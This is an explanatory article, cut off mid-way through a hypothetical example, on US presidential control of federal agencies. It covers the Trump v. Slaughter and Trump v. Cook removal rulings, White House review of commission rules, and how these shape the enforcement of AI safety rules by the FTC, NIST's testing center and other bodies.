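# Presidential control of federal agencies and the enforcement of AI safety rules in the United States

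## Which federal bodies oversee AI, and what makes an agency independent?

Presidential control of federal agencies is the power of the President, and of White House staff acting in the President's name, to choose, direct and dismiss the officials who carry out federal law. Congress writes the statutes and the courts settle disputes over them, while agencies investigate companies, write detailed rules, buy goods and bring cases. The work on artificial intelligence (AI) is scattered across several bodies. Congress created most of them long before chatbots existed, and none has a general statutory duty to keep AI safe.

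Americans have argued for more than a century about how tightly a President should control federal agencies. Supporters of presidential control want officials with power over private firms to answer to someone voters elected, while supporters of independence want to keep expert judgments and cases against particular companies at some distance from the White House. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave supporters of presidential control a large victory in Trump v. Slaughter, which lets the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), from Congress's in-house research office, the Congressional Research Service, explains the decision.

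The argument matters in practice for AI because a safety rule does little good if the government enforces it against one company but not against a rival that does the same thing, or if the rule ends when the President who made it leaves office. The likelihood of either outcome depends on which agency holds the power and what kind of rule it is enforcing.

### Executive and independent agencies

An executive agency is a department or bureau, such as the Commerce Department, whose head the President has always been able to dismiss at will. An independent agency is usually a commission of several members, whose heads Congress tried to shield from such dismissal. No single statute distinguishes the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) lists six features that independent agencies tend to share, and an agency can lack some of them and still count as independent.

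The best-known feature of an independent agency is for-cause removal protection, a statutory rule that the President may dismiss an official only for stated reasons, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A policy disagreement does not qualify. Another feature is leadership by a board instead of a single head. Congress often limits how many seats one party may hold on the board and staggers the members' terms so that they do not all expire together.

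The other four features exempt an agency from checks by two offices that the President runs directly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, normally vets what agencies tell Congress about legislation, reviews their major rules before publication and edits their budget requests. The Justice Department normally handles their lawsuits. Congress has let some agencies bypass one or more of these checks. The FTC, for instance, may argue its own case in the Supreme Court if the Solicitor General, the government's chief advocate there, refuses to. The exemption from rule review is less secure than the others because President Clinton granted it in 1993 by executive order, a written presidential instruction to the executive branch that a later President can revoke with another order.

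The FTC has the classic design of an independent agency. The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) provided for five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, who serve seven-year terms and are removable only for cause. The first five terms ran for three, four, five, six and seven years, and anyone who fills a vacancy serves only the rest of the departed member's term, so the terms stay staggered. Between two and four of the five terms expire in any four-year period. Even at its strongest, the design therefore slowed a President's control of the commission but did not prevent it.

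A fixed term without a for-cause removal clause may discourage a President from dismissing an official but cannot prevent it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026). The report identifies 33 executive-branch boards and commissions with at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed member, and finds for-cause clauses in the founding statutes of 16. Lower courts have inferred the same protection in some other statutes that do not state it, including the one behind the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Legal protection has never guaranteed independent conduct, since an appointee may still follow the President's wishes out of conviction or for political advantage.

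### What each body can make an AI company do

The FTC comes closest to a general regulator of AI companies. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, terms it defines in a memo on its powers (FTC, 2025). A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Advertising a safety test that the company never ran would easily meet the definition of deception. Both definitions are harder to apply to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the people in danger may never have been the company's customers.

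The FTC can investigate a company by issuing a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to produce documents, testify or answer written questions. It can also order companies to file reports for a general study, even if it isn't investigating a particular violation. If it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it can bring a case. The company may settle through a consent order, accepting binding terms without admitting liability. The FTC takes public comment, ordinarily for thirty days, before it makes the order final. A federal court can then impose a civil penalty for each violation of the order.

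Congress left banks, airlines and telephone carriers largely outside the FTC's authority because other agencies regulate them. These sector regulators, which include both executive agencies and commissions, apply their ordinary powers to AI used in their fields. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and bank supervisors examine the models that lenders use. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most federal regulatory effort on AI consisted of agencies using their existing authority, considering whether they needed more, and seeking voluntary commitments from industry.

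The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, is one of the bodies that tests frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. NIST also writes technical standards and guidance that describe good practice, which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. It released its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, "for voluntary use".

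The government's AI testing body, here called the Center, is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, which the President told agencies to adopt, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). NIST says on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the Center signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Center also drafts guidance. NIST announced that one current draft, on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided, is open for comment until February 2027.

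The Center cannot make a developer hand over a model. Describing the intention in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people want somewhere to ask whether a model is safe and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and signals-intelligence service, acquired a similar role under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Its director decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. These assessments may build on the Center's existing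 work under its agreements with major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Participation is optional, and a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* says the scheme must not be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several weaknesses in a voluntary review scheme: big developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. According to the same report, the administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

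Two bodies with no AI safety mission hold some of the strongest powers over AI. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which decides which chips, software and technical knowledge need a licence before they leave the country. A company that exports without a required licence risks fines and prosecution. The bureau can impose the requirement on everyone through a published rule, or on a single company through an is-informed letter notifying it that it now needs a licence for a given export.

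The Pentagon has leverage over AI companies as a buyer, since it can write conditions on a model's design or use into a contract, or refuse to buy. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president directed the national-security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This is a kind of safety requirement, but it binds only suppliers that want the agencies' business. Beyond choosing a different supplier, the government can designate a company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude the company from federal, especially military, contracts.

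Few of these bodies ever had formal independence. The Center answers through NIST to the Commerce Secretary, who sets its tasks. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists six tasks that Lutnick assigned when he reorganised the Center in June 2025. NIST (2025) told its advisers that he did so "under the direction of President Trump". The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and the national laboratories that work with AI companies belong to the Energy Department. The bodies that test frontier models had no for-cause protection for Slaughter to remove. Any insulation they had came from their staff's expertise and from companies' willingness to trust them with unreleased models. The ruling matters most for the FTC and other commissions, which deal with AI mainly after a product has reached the public.

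### From pledge to statute

The phrase "AI safety rule" covers instruments of very different legal force, of which a pledge is the weakest. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a pledge with President Trump, the September accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms also say that the companies should police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But the accord is voluntary, and missing the deadline would not in itself break any law.

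The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Kind of rule | Example | Cost of a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The September accord | No penalty for the breach itself | The company |
| Technical standard or guidance | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | None, unless a law or contract adopts it | NIST |
| Contract term | Neutrality condition on language models that agencies buy | Loss of the sale or contract | The parties; for future purchases, the President |
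| Consent order | An FTC settlement with one company | A civil penalty for each violation | The FTC, after notice and a chance for a hearing |
| Regulation | An FTC trade rule or an export-control rule | Civil penalties, and for exports criminal ones too | The agency, with a new rule, or a court |
| Statute | The TAKE IT DOWN Act | Whatever Congress laid down | Congress or a court |

The contract example comes from a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which lets agencies buy only large language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The House Science Committee notes that developers can satisfy the neutrality part by releasing certain information about the model, such as its evaluations. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues for a whole class of people or firms, under a power that Congress gave it. Regulations take the FTC a long time to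 make because it needs reason to believe that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent before it can start on a rule against it, and it must then offer hearings with some cross-examination.

A consent order is quicker but easier to undo. The FTC's founding statute lets it reopen its final orders and set them aside if it thinks that the facts or law have changed enough, or that the public interest requires it. Voluntary commitments can also have legal consequences. A company that misleads its customers with a safety pledge may face a deception case, and a purchasing contract can make a voluntary standard binding.

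Executive orders have no fixed place in the table because they bind officials directly but can bind companies only through a power Congress has already granted. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industry and national defence. The order legally required developers to report to the government on the training, testing and ownership of certain powerful models, at first those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which required no vote in Congress.

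As of December 2026, no federal statute sets binding safety duties for developers of frontier models. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, none of them law. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected federal AI legislation lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. States have moved a little further. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes modest state laws that mirror existing industry practice, while more demanding proposals failed. At the federal level, then, "enforcing AI safety rules" mostly means applying general consumer law, contract terms and export controls, or holding companies to their voluntary promises.

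### Consistency and durability

Such a patchwork can be judged by its consistency and durability. Oversight is consistent if the government treats like cases alike, regardless of the company or who holds office. It is durable if its rules and institutions keep working after the administration that created them has gone. A rule can have one quality without the other. Biden's reporting requirement applied the same numerical threshold to every developer, but it ended on the first day of the next presidency. The FTC's consumer-protection mandate has outlasted many presidents, but the word "unfair" is so broad that each set of commissioners has a great deal of choice about whom to pursue.

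The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that defends independent agencies, argues in *Rule of Law* that fixed, staggered terms prevent "complete upheaval" when a new President arrives but still give that President some influence through appointments. This argument is about how commissions are designed and does not establish how they have behaved in practice. Stability also has a drawback, because voters may reasonably want the President they have just elected to be able to change a rule that is mistaken or that technology has made outdated.

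A President has four main ways to control how agencies handle AI. The first is removal, which means dismissing the people at the top of an agency. The second is direction, which means steering officials who keep their jobs through orders, budget decisions and rule reviews. The power of removal strengthens direction, since a commissioner who can be dismissed over one decision has reason to listen to the White House. The third is staffing, which means control over the career staff, the civil servants who are hired on merit and normally stay when administrations change. An agency that loses its specialists may be unable to use its legal powers, even if it keeps all of them. The fourth is pressure on companies, which means using a contract, a licence or a public threat, outside the agencies' ordinary procedures, to get a company to do something that no general rule requires.

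## Can the President fire the heads of regulatory commissions?

The President can now dismiss members of almost any regulatory commission for any reason, including a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court changed the law on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a 6–3 decision about a dismissed FTC commissioner. On the same day, a differently divided Court kept the Federal Reserve, the central bank, protected from such dismissals. The reasoning in the two cases bears on whether Congress could give an AI regulator the same independence.

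### Humphrey's Executor and the cases that narrowed it

The Constitution lets the President appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, but impeachment is the only procedure it provides for removing them. The leading early case on dismissal was Myers v. United States (1926), over President Wilson's firing of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, held the statute unconstitutional. He reasoned that a President who has to see that the laws are faithfully executed must be able to remove people for whom he can no longer be responsible.

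Nine years later the Court decided differently about the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), a unanimous Court sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". In the justices' view, the commission helped Congress by investigating and by filling in the details of a general standard, and it helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust cases. They called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and held that Congress could limit the President's power to fire the people who did it.

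Congress then created dozens of bodies on this model. Within weeks of the decision, the House added the same protection to its bill for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. Courts at first applied the precedent broadly to multi-member boards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Court weakened the reasoning behind its 1935 precedent before it weakened the result. In Morrison v. Olson (1988) it upheld removal protection for a special prosecutor who investigated senior officials. It asked whether the restriction interfered with the President's constitutional duties, and conceded in a footnote that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, "at least to some degree". Free Enterprise Fund (2010) struck down a double layer of protection, in which the President could not freely dismiss the commissioners, and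 the commissioners could not freely dismiss the board members they supervised. Seila Law (2020) ended protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then the 1935 precedent covered little beyond multi-member expert commissions, though the FTC was the original example of one.

### The dismissals of March 2025

The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when President Trump began his second term. He named a new chair, and the outgoing one, Lina Khan, resigned her seat, as is customary, which left the commission split two to two. In March 2025, while Khan's replacement was still before the Senate, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He had nominated Slaughter himself in 2018. He did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's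 priorities, and cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency.

Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and his claim lapsed. Slaughter won in the district court, which considered itself bound by Humphrey's Executor and barred officials from interfering with her work. A divided appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, finding that the government could not win while the precedent stood. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in a short order on September 22, 2025, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), and took the case before the appeals court could decide it in full. Slaughter therefore stayed out of office for the nine months before the Court reached a judgment.

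### The majority's argument

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion rests on three premises: the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, the FTC exercises executive power, and anyone who exercises that power must be removable by the President at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues mainly against the third premise.

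Article II vests "the executive Power" in one person, the President. Roberts explains this as a deliberate break with the state governments of the 1780s, where most governors could act only with a council's consent. Alexander Hamilton argued in the Federalist Papers, the essays that urged ratification of the Constitution, that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Sotomayor agrees that there is only one President, but objects that this doesn't settle what the executive power includes. Hamilton also provides support for her view, since he wrote in a later essay that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts answers that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power.

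**The FTC exercises that power.** This is the majority's strongest point. The commission writes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges some cases in-house and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States, under about 80 statutes. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Such a body is hard to describe as a mere assistant to Congress and the courts, and Sotomayor does not really try. She argues that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring cases, so the earlier Court had approved removal protection for much the same agency. She adds that if the powers Congress added later were the problem, the justices could have struck down those powers and left the commissioners' protection in place.

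**Those who exercise executive power must be removable.** The decision depended on this premise, and the evidence for it is more contested than Roberts allows. He relies heavily on a 1789 debate in the First Congress over a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs. The bill described the department's head as "removable by the President". Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, others thought Congress could choose the rule, and James Madison's group thought the President already had the power. The House dropped the phrase because it might look as if Congress were giving him the power, and adopted wording that assumed he already had it. Roberts concludes that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

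Sotomayor replies that the House was debating the Senate's part in dismissals and never voted on whether Congress could require the President to have a good reason. She says nearly every scholar who has studied the episode agrees, including some who favour a strong presidency. One of them, Saikrishna Prakash, reached that conclusion in a 2006 article. The majority cites his later work with Aditya Bamzai, in which they acknowledge that Parliament could override the English Crown's practice of dismissing officials at pleasure. Another historian she cites, Jed Shugerman, found that the Crown had no power to dismiss the holders of many high English offices. If so, the phrase "executive power" did not obviously include an unlimited right of removal when Americans adopted it.

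This summary of the scholarship comes from a dissenting judge, and the majority cites its own evidence. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in 1807 that the 1789 decision had fixed the President's removal power in the Constitution. Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1833 that the vote seemed to express Congress's view that legislation could not abridge the power, though he had listed the same point as a question one page earlier. Early institutions don't settle the question either. Sotomayor points to the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt and whose five members included the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Roberts notes that the other three were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could dismiss at any time.

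Sotomayor's better historical evidence begins in 1887, when Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, a for-cause clause. More than a dozen Presidents have since worked with commissions of that type almost without protest. Roberts does not think long use can cure a constitutional defect. He cites a 1983 decision in which the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel executive actions, even though Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times in 50 years.

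The founding-era record shows that Presidents could ordinarily dismiss officials, but it leaves real doubt about whether Congress could set conditions on dismissal. The majority has a stronger argument about accountability, which does not depend on what the House meant in 1789. Roberts argues that voters can punish a President for what an agency does only if the President controls the agency. He adds that officials protected from the President are still subject to politics, and quotes a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a professor, observed that insulating officials from the President tends to increase Congress's hold over them.

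Sotomayor sets two other values against accountability: continuity in government and impartial treatment of the people and firms it regulates. These correspond closely to durability and consistency. She warns that commissioners who fear dismissal could be used to punish a President's enemies and reward allies. She also points out that Presidents already had influence through the budget and their choice of chair, and that the FTC's priorities plainly shifted between administrations. This helps her show that the old design left room for democratic control, but it also weakens the claim that removal protection kept policy stable.

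Both sides then argued over whether to keep a precedent that so many statutes had relied on. Roberts called Humphrey's Executor "a result in search of a rationale" and argued that Congress could not gain a right to the President's power by using it for a long time. Sotomayor answered that respect for precedent serves a purpose only if it sometimes protects decisions that later judges think are mistaken.

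Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately. He argues that Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and judge cases quite possibly because the President could not control them. Now the President holds those powers as well. A business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one commission, he writes, only to face a hostile new rule from a second and an in-house prosecution by a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a President would probably veto the attempt, so a grant that once needed a simple majority may need two-thirds of both houses to undo. Gorsuch would have the courts enforce stricter limits on what Congress can delegate. Those limits could make AI safety harder to regulate, since a statute requiring an agency to keep advanced models "safe" is the sort of open-ended mandate he distrusts.

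### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

The companion case began in August 2025, when the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. Trump posted that Cook "must resign, now!!!" and days later purported to dismiss her. No President had tried to fire a governor before in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Her term runs to 2038, and the statute allows removal only "for cause".

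The justices let Cook stay in office while the litigation continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports a five-to-four vote. Roberts also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. The immediate ground was procedural. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding, and a social media post provided none of these. The majority also rejected the government's view that "cause" covers almost any concern about an official's conduct or integrity. It set a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

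That left the question of why the protection was constitutional, given what the same Court had held about the FTC. In answer, Roberts points to the First Bank of the United States (1791) and the Second (1816), which both did public work for the nation's finances outside the President's control. Private shareholders chose all of the First Bank's directors and 20 of the Second's 25. Hamilton thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition in a more complex economy. It sets its own budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help decide its policy.

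The distinction has critics on both sides. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would let the President dismiss governors at will, objected that the early banks had no governmental power, since they did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. He said the designers of the Federal Reserve copied European central banks and scorned the American tradition. Sotomayor accepted the history but asked why it should protect only a body concerned with monetary policy. Kagan had made a similar complaint in May 2025, when the Court let Trump keep two other officials out of office while their cases went on. The Court's order described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan answered that its independence rested on the same foundations as that of the other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

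Practical concerns also played a part. The government did not contest the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve's protection, and Kavanaugh wrote that leaving the question open could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it gives Congress no principle for deciding which other agencies may have the same protection. The Federal Reserve's own position isn't entirely secure either. The Court declined to define "cause" in full, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that Trump remains free to try again.

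### Could an AI regulator claim the same ground?

An AI regulator with enforcement power would almost certainly not qualify for the central bank's exception to the President's removal power, because the Supreme Court based that exception on the bank's historical predecessors, and a regulator of AI models has none from the 1790s. Part of the policy case for an independent central bank still applies. An AI regulator would also have to resist short-term temptations, such as clearing a risky model because its maker is about to announce a large investment, and its findings would be less useful if companies suspected political interference.

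Two further points count against the claim. First, Roberts added a footnote warning that his ruling does not cover new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Congress therefore could not count on protecting general AI oversight from presidential control by assigning it to the Federal Reserve, though the Federal Reserve's existing supervision of banks can still cover the models they use. Second, Sotomayor names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the commissions likely to lose their independence, although few subjects call for more technical judgment or carry a greater risk of disaster than reactor safety. If danger and expertise were enough to earn an exception, that commission would have a stronger case than a new AI agency.

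The Supreme Court did not reject the idea that a body can be independent of the President if it exercises no executive power, and it gave work "of an investigative and informative nature" to help Congress as an example. An AI body that only studied models and reported to legislators might qualify, but it could not fine a developer, block a release or write a binding rule.

### What the ruling leaves open

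The justices did not strike down the rule that no more than three FTC commissioners may belong to the same party. Roberts noted that in prior cases the Court had struck only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force. But without protection from removal, the other safeguards lose much of their effect. A President can dismiss every commissioner from the opposing party, and the cap does not require anyone to fill the empty seats. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. The seven-year term is likewise now a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum.

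**Adjudicators.** The majority expressly left out of its ruling the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the ordinary judiciary. Sotomayor asked what this means for bodies that mostly decide cases but also do other work, such as the NLRB and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The majority gave no test for distinguishing such bodies from the FTC, whose in-house judging it treated as executive.

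**Lower officers and career staff.** An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect "inferior officers", officials below the top rank whom a department head appoints, from removal, and the Court did not overrule it. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the decision does not directly address these officers or civil servants but "opens the door" to arguments that the President may remove them too. Roberts quotes Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the President down to "the lowest officers", and that reasoning is hard to limit to commissioners. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its argument would cover inferior officers and perhaps career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia administrative law scholar, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's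 language is "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. That is still a prediction, and civil-service statutes continue to apply, although the administration has separately taken tens of thousands of positions outside their main protections by reclassifying the jobs as policy-making.

### Which AI regulators does the ruling reach?

The justices decided only the FTC's case. *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (DLA Piper, 2026), from another law firm, interprets the decision as letting the President dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The majority's test supports this interpretation, since most commissions both make and enforce rules. The table lists commissions that the justices discussed in *Slaughter* and whose general mandates touch AI.

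| Commission | Where its work meets AI |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive practices by AI companies |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Companies' claims to investors about AI; automated trading and advice |
| Federal Communications Commission | Phone calls that use AI-generated voices |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Hiring software that discriminates |
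| National Labor Relations Board | Software that employers use to monitor workers who organise |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Toys and other household products that contain AI |
| Federal Election Commission | AI-made material in campaign advertising |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Power supply and grid connections for data centres |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licences for reactors that would power data centres |

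These bodies were not all in the same position before the ruling. Gorsuch notes that the election commission, like the securities commission, had no for-cause clause in its statute. The NLRB may still argue that it is mainly a tribunal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had by then also dismissed Democrats from agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. A 2025 executive order had already given him another form of control by extending White House review to many commissions' rules.

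The decision does not change who can dismiss the heads of NIST and the Center, who had no for-cause protection to lose. Roberts warned that if Slaughter's argument succeeded, Congress could "commandeer" agencies including their parent, the Commerce Department. Before June 2026, Congress could have moved the Center's testing into a new commission, given the commissioners for-cause protection, and let them order a developer to fix or withhold a model. It can still create such a commission, but the President could dismiss its members at will.

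## How does the White House direct an agency without firing anyone?

Dismissing a commissioner changes who runs an agency, but to shape the content of its rules, Presidents review rules, issue orders, make budget decisions, and decide what the law means for everyone who works in the executive branch. They used these tools mainly on executive agencies until February 18, 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended them to the independent commissions, sixteen months before the Slaughter ruling.

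### Review of draft rules

The Congressional Research Service (2005) traces White House review of draft rules to President Nixon, who required agencies to circulate draft environmental, consumer-protection and workplace-safety rules within the executive branch. President Reagan extended review to all major rules of executive agencies, and President Clinton replaced Reagan's system in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. Clinton's order, as amended, still governs the process (White House, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, 2025). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, carries out the reviews.

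An agency first sends OIRA a list of the rules it is planning and marks those it considers "significant". OIRA then has ten working days to add others. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm an industry, jobs or public safety. It also counts if it may conflict with another agency's work or change the budgetary effect of benefit or loan programmes. Finally, a rule is significant if it may raise "novel legal or policy issues", including issues that arise from the President's priorities, and almost any rule on AI would meet that test.

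For each significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For the most expensive rules, the agency must also quantify those costs and benefits where feasible and compare the rule with alternatives. OIRA has 90 days to decide, or 120 if the director of OMB approves an extension. It can clear the draft or return it with a written explanation. An agency head who disagrees can object in writing. If the two sides still disagree, the President settles the dispute or asks the Vice President to do so.

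OIRA hardly ever formally refuses a draft rule, and it has little need to, because it can hold a draft for months. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, which compiles OIRA's own counts, shows no refusals from 2017 to January 2026. In 2025 OIRA completed 450 reviews. It cleared 325 rules with changes and only 23 without, while agencies withdrew 86, including 71 in January, when the presidency changed hands. Changes were also common under President Biden, with 486 in 554 reviews in 2024. The counts don't show who asked for a change or how much it mattered, and an agency may withdraw a draft for its own reasons.

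### Executive Order 14215

President Trump's order, published in the Federal Register (2025), ended the commissions' exemption from this review. His stated reason was that earlier administrations had let commissions use executive power without enough accountability to the President, and through him to the public. Clark (2025), OIRA's acting head, told the commissions how to comply in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*. He applied the review to guidance documents as well as rules, so a commission can't avoid it by issuing its policy as advice.

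Other parts of the order deal with how an agency interprets the law, spends its money and sets its priorities:

- **Law.** The President's and the Attorney General's opinions on legal questions bind every executive-branch employee. Nobody may present a different interpretation as the government's position, in a rule or in court, without permission from one of them. The FTC may still send its own lawyers to court, but under the order they cannot argue for an interpretation of the law that the Attorney General has rejected.
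- **Money.** OMB reviews commissions' spending against the President's priorities. It can adjust their apportionments, the portions in which it releases money that Congress has voted, and can forbid spending on a particular activity where the law allows.
- **Priorities.** OMB sets performance standards for the heads of commissions and must clear their strategic plans. Chairs must consult regularly with OMB and two White House policy councils, and each commission must create a post for a White House liaison, filled by a political appointee.

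The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, so a significant Federal Reserve rule on banks' use of AI would go to OIRA. Regulatory review applies only to statements of general policy, so it does not cover a lawsuit against one company, a consent order or an is-informed letter. The order's provisions on legal interpretation and spending can still affect such cases.

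Clark gave the commissions until April 21, 2025, four days after his memo, to comply fully with the review process. In May, OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia. The commissions were still submitting drafts in late November 2026, when OIRA's public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, showed 186 pending reviews. Four of the ten newest entries came from commissions. One was a joint policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department, which confirms that guidance is also reviewed.

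The President can also order a commission to start work on something. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the FCC to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to issue a policy statement on state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework*. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that the White House probably chose a non-binding statement partly because an FTC trade rule takes about seven years. The FTC had 90 days to issue the statement. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that the agency published a proposed version on July 1, 2026, which was more than three months after the deadline.

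### An AI safety rule from draft to publication

Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission wants to make manufacturers test whether their AI toys give children dangerous instructions. The rule is imaginary, but the steps below follow the executive orders and Clark's guidance.

1. The chair discusses the commission's priorities with OMB and the White House policy councils. OMB could object to the toy project or, within the law, forbid spending on it. The White House can therefore stop the rule before anyone has drafted it.

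2. The commission looks for old rules to cut. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2025). Clark applies this to commissions unless a statute exempts them. A commission with few outdated rules may have to wait.

3. The commission's lawyers decide whether its statute covers a toy's conversation as well as its physical parts. If the Attorney General concludes that it doesn't, they cannot defend the rule on that basis.

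4. OIRA decides whether the rule is significant. Clark interprets the "novel issues" test to include concerns from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for rules of great importance. A novel rule on AI would probably qualify and go to full review.

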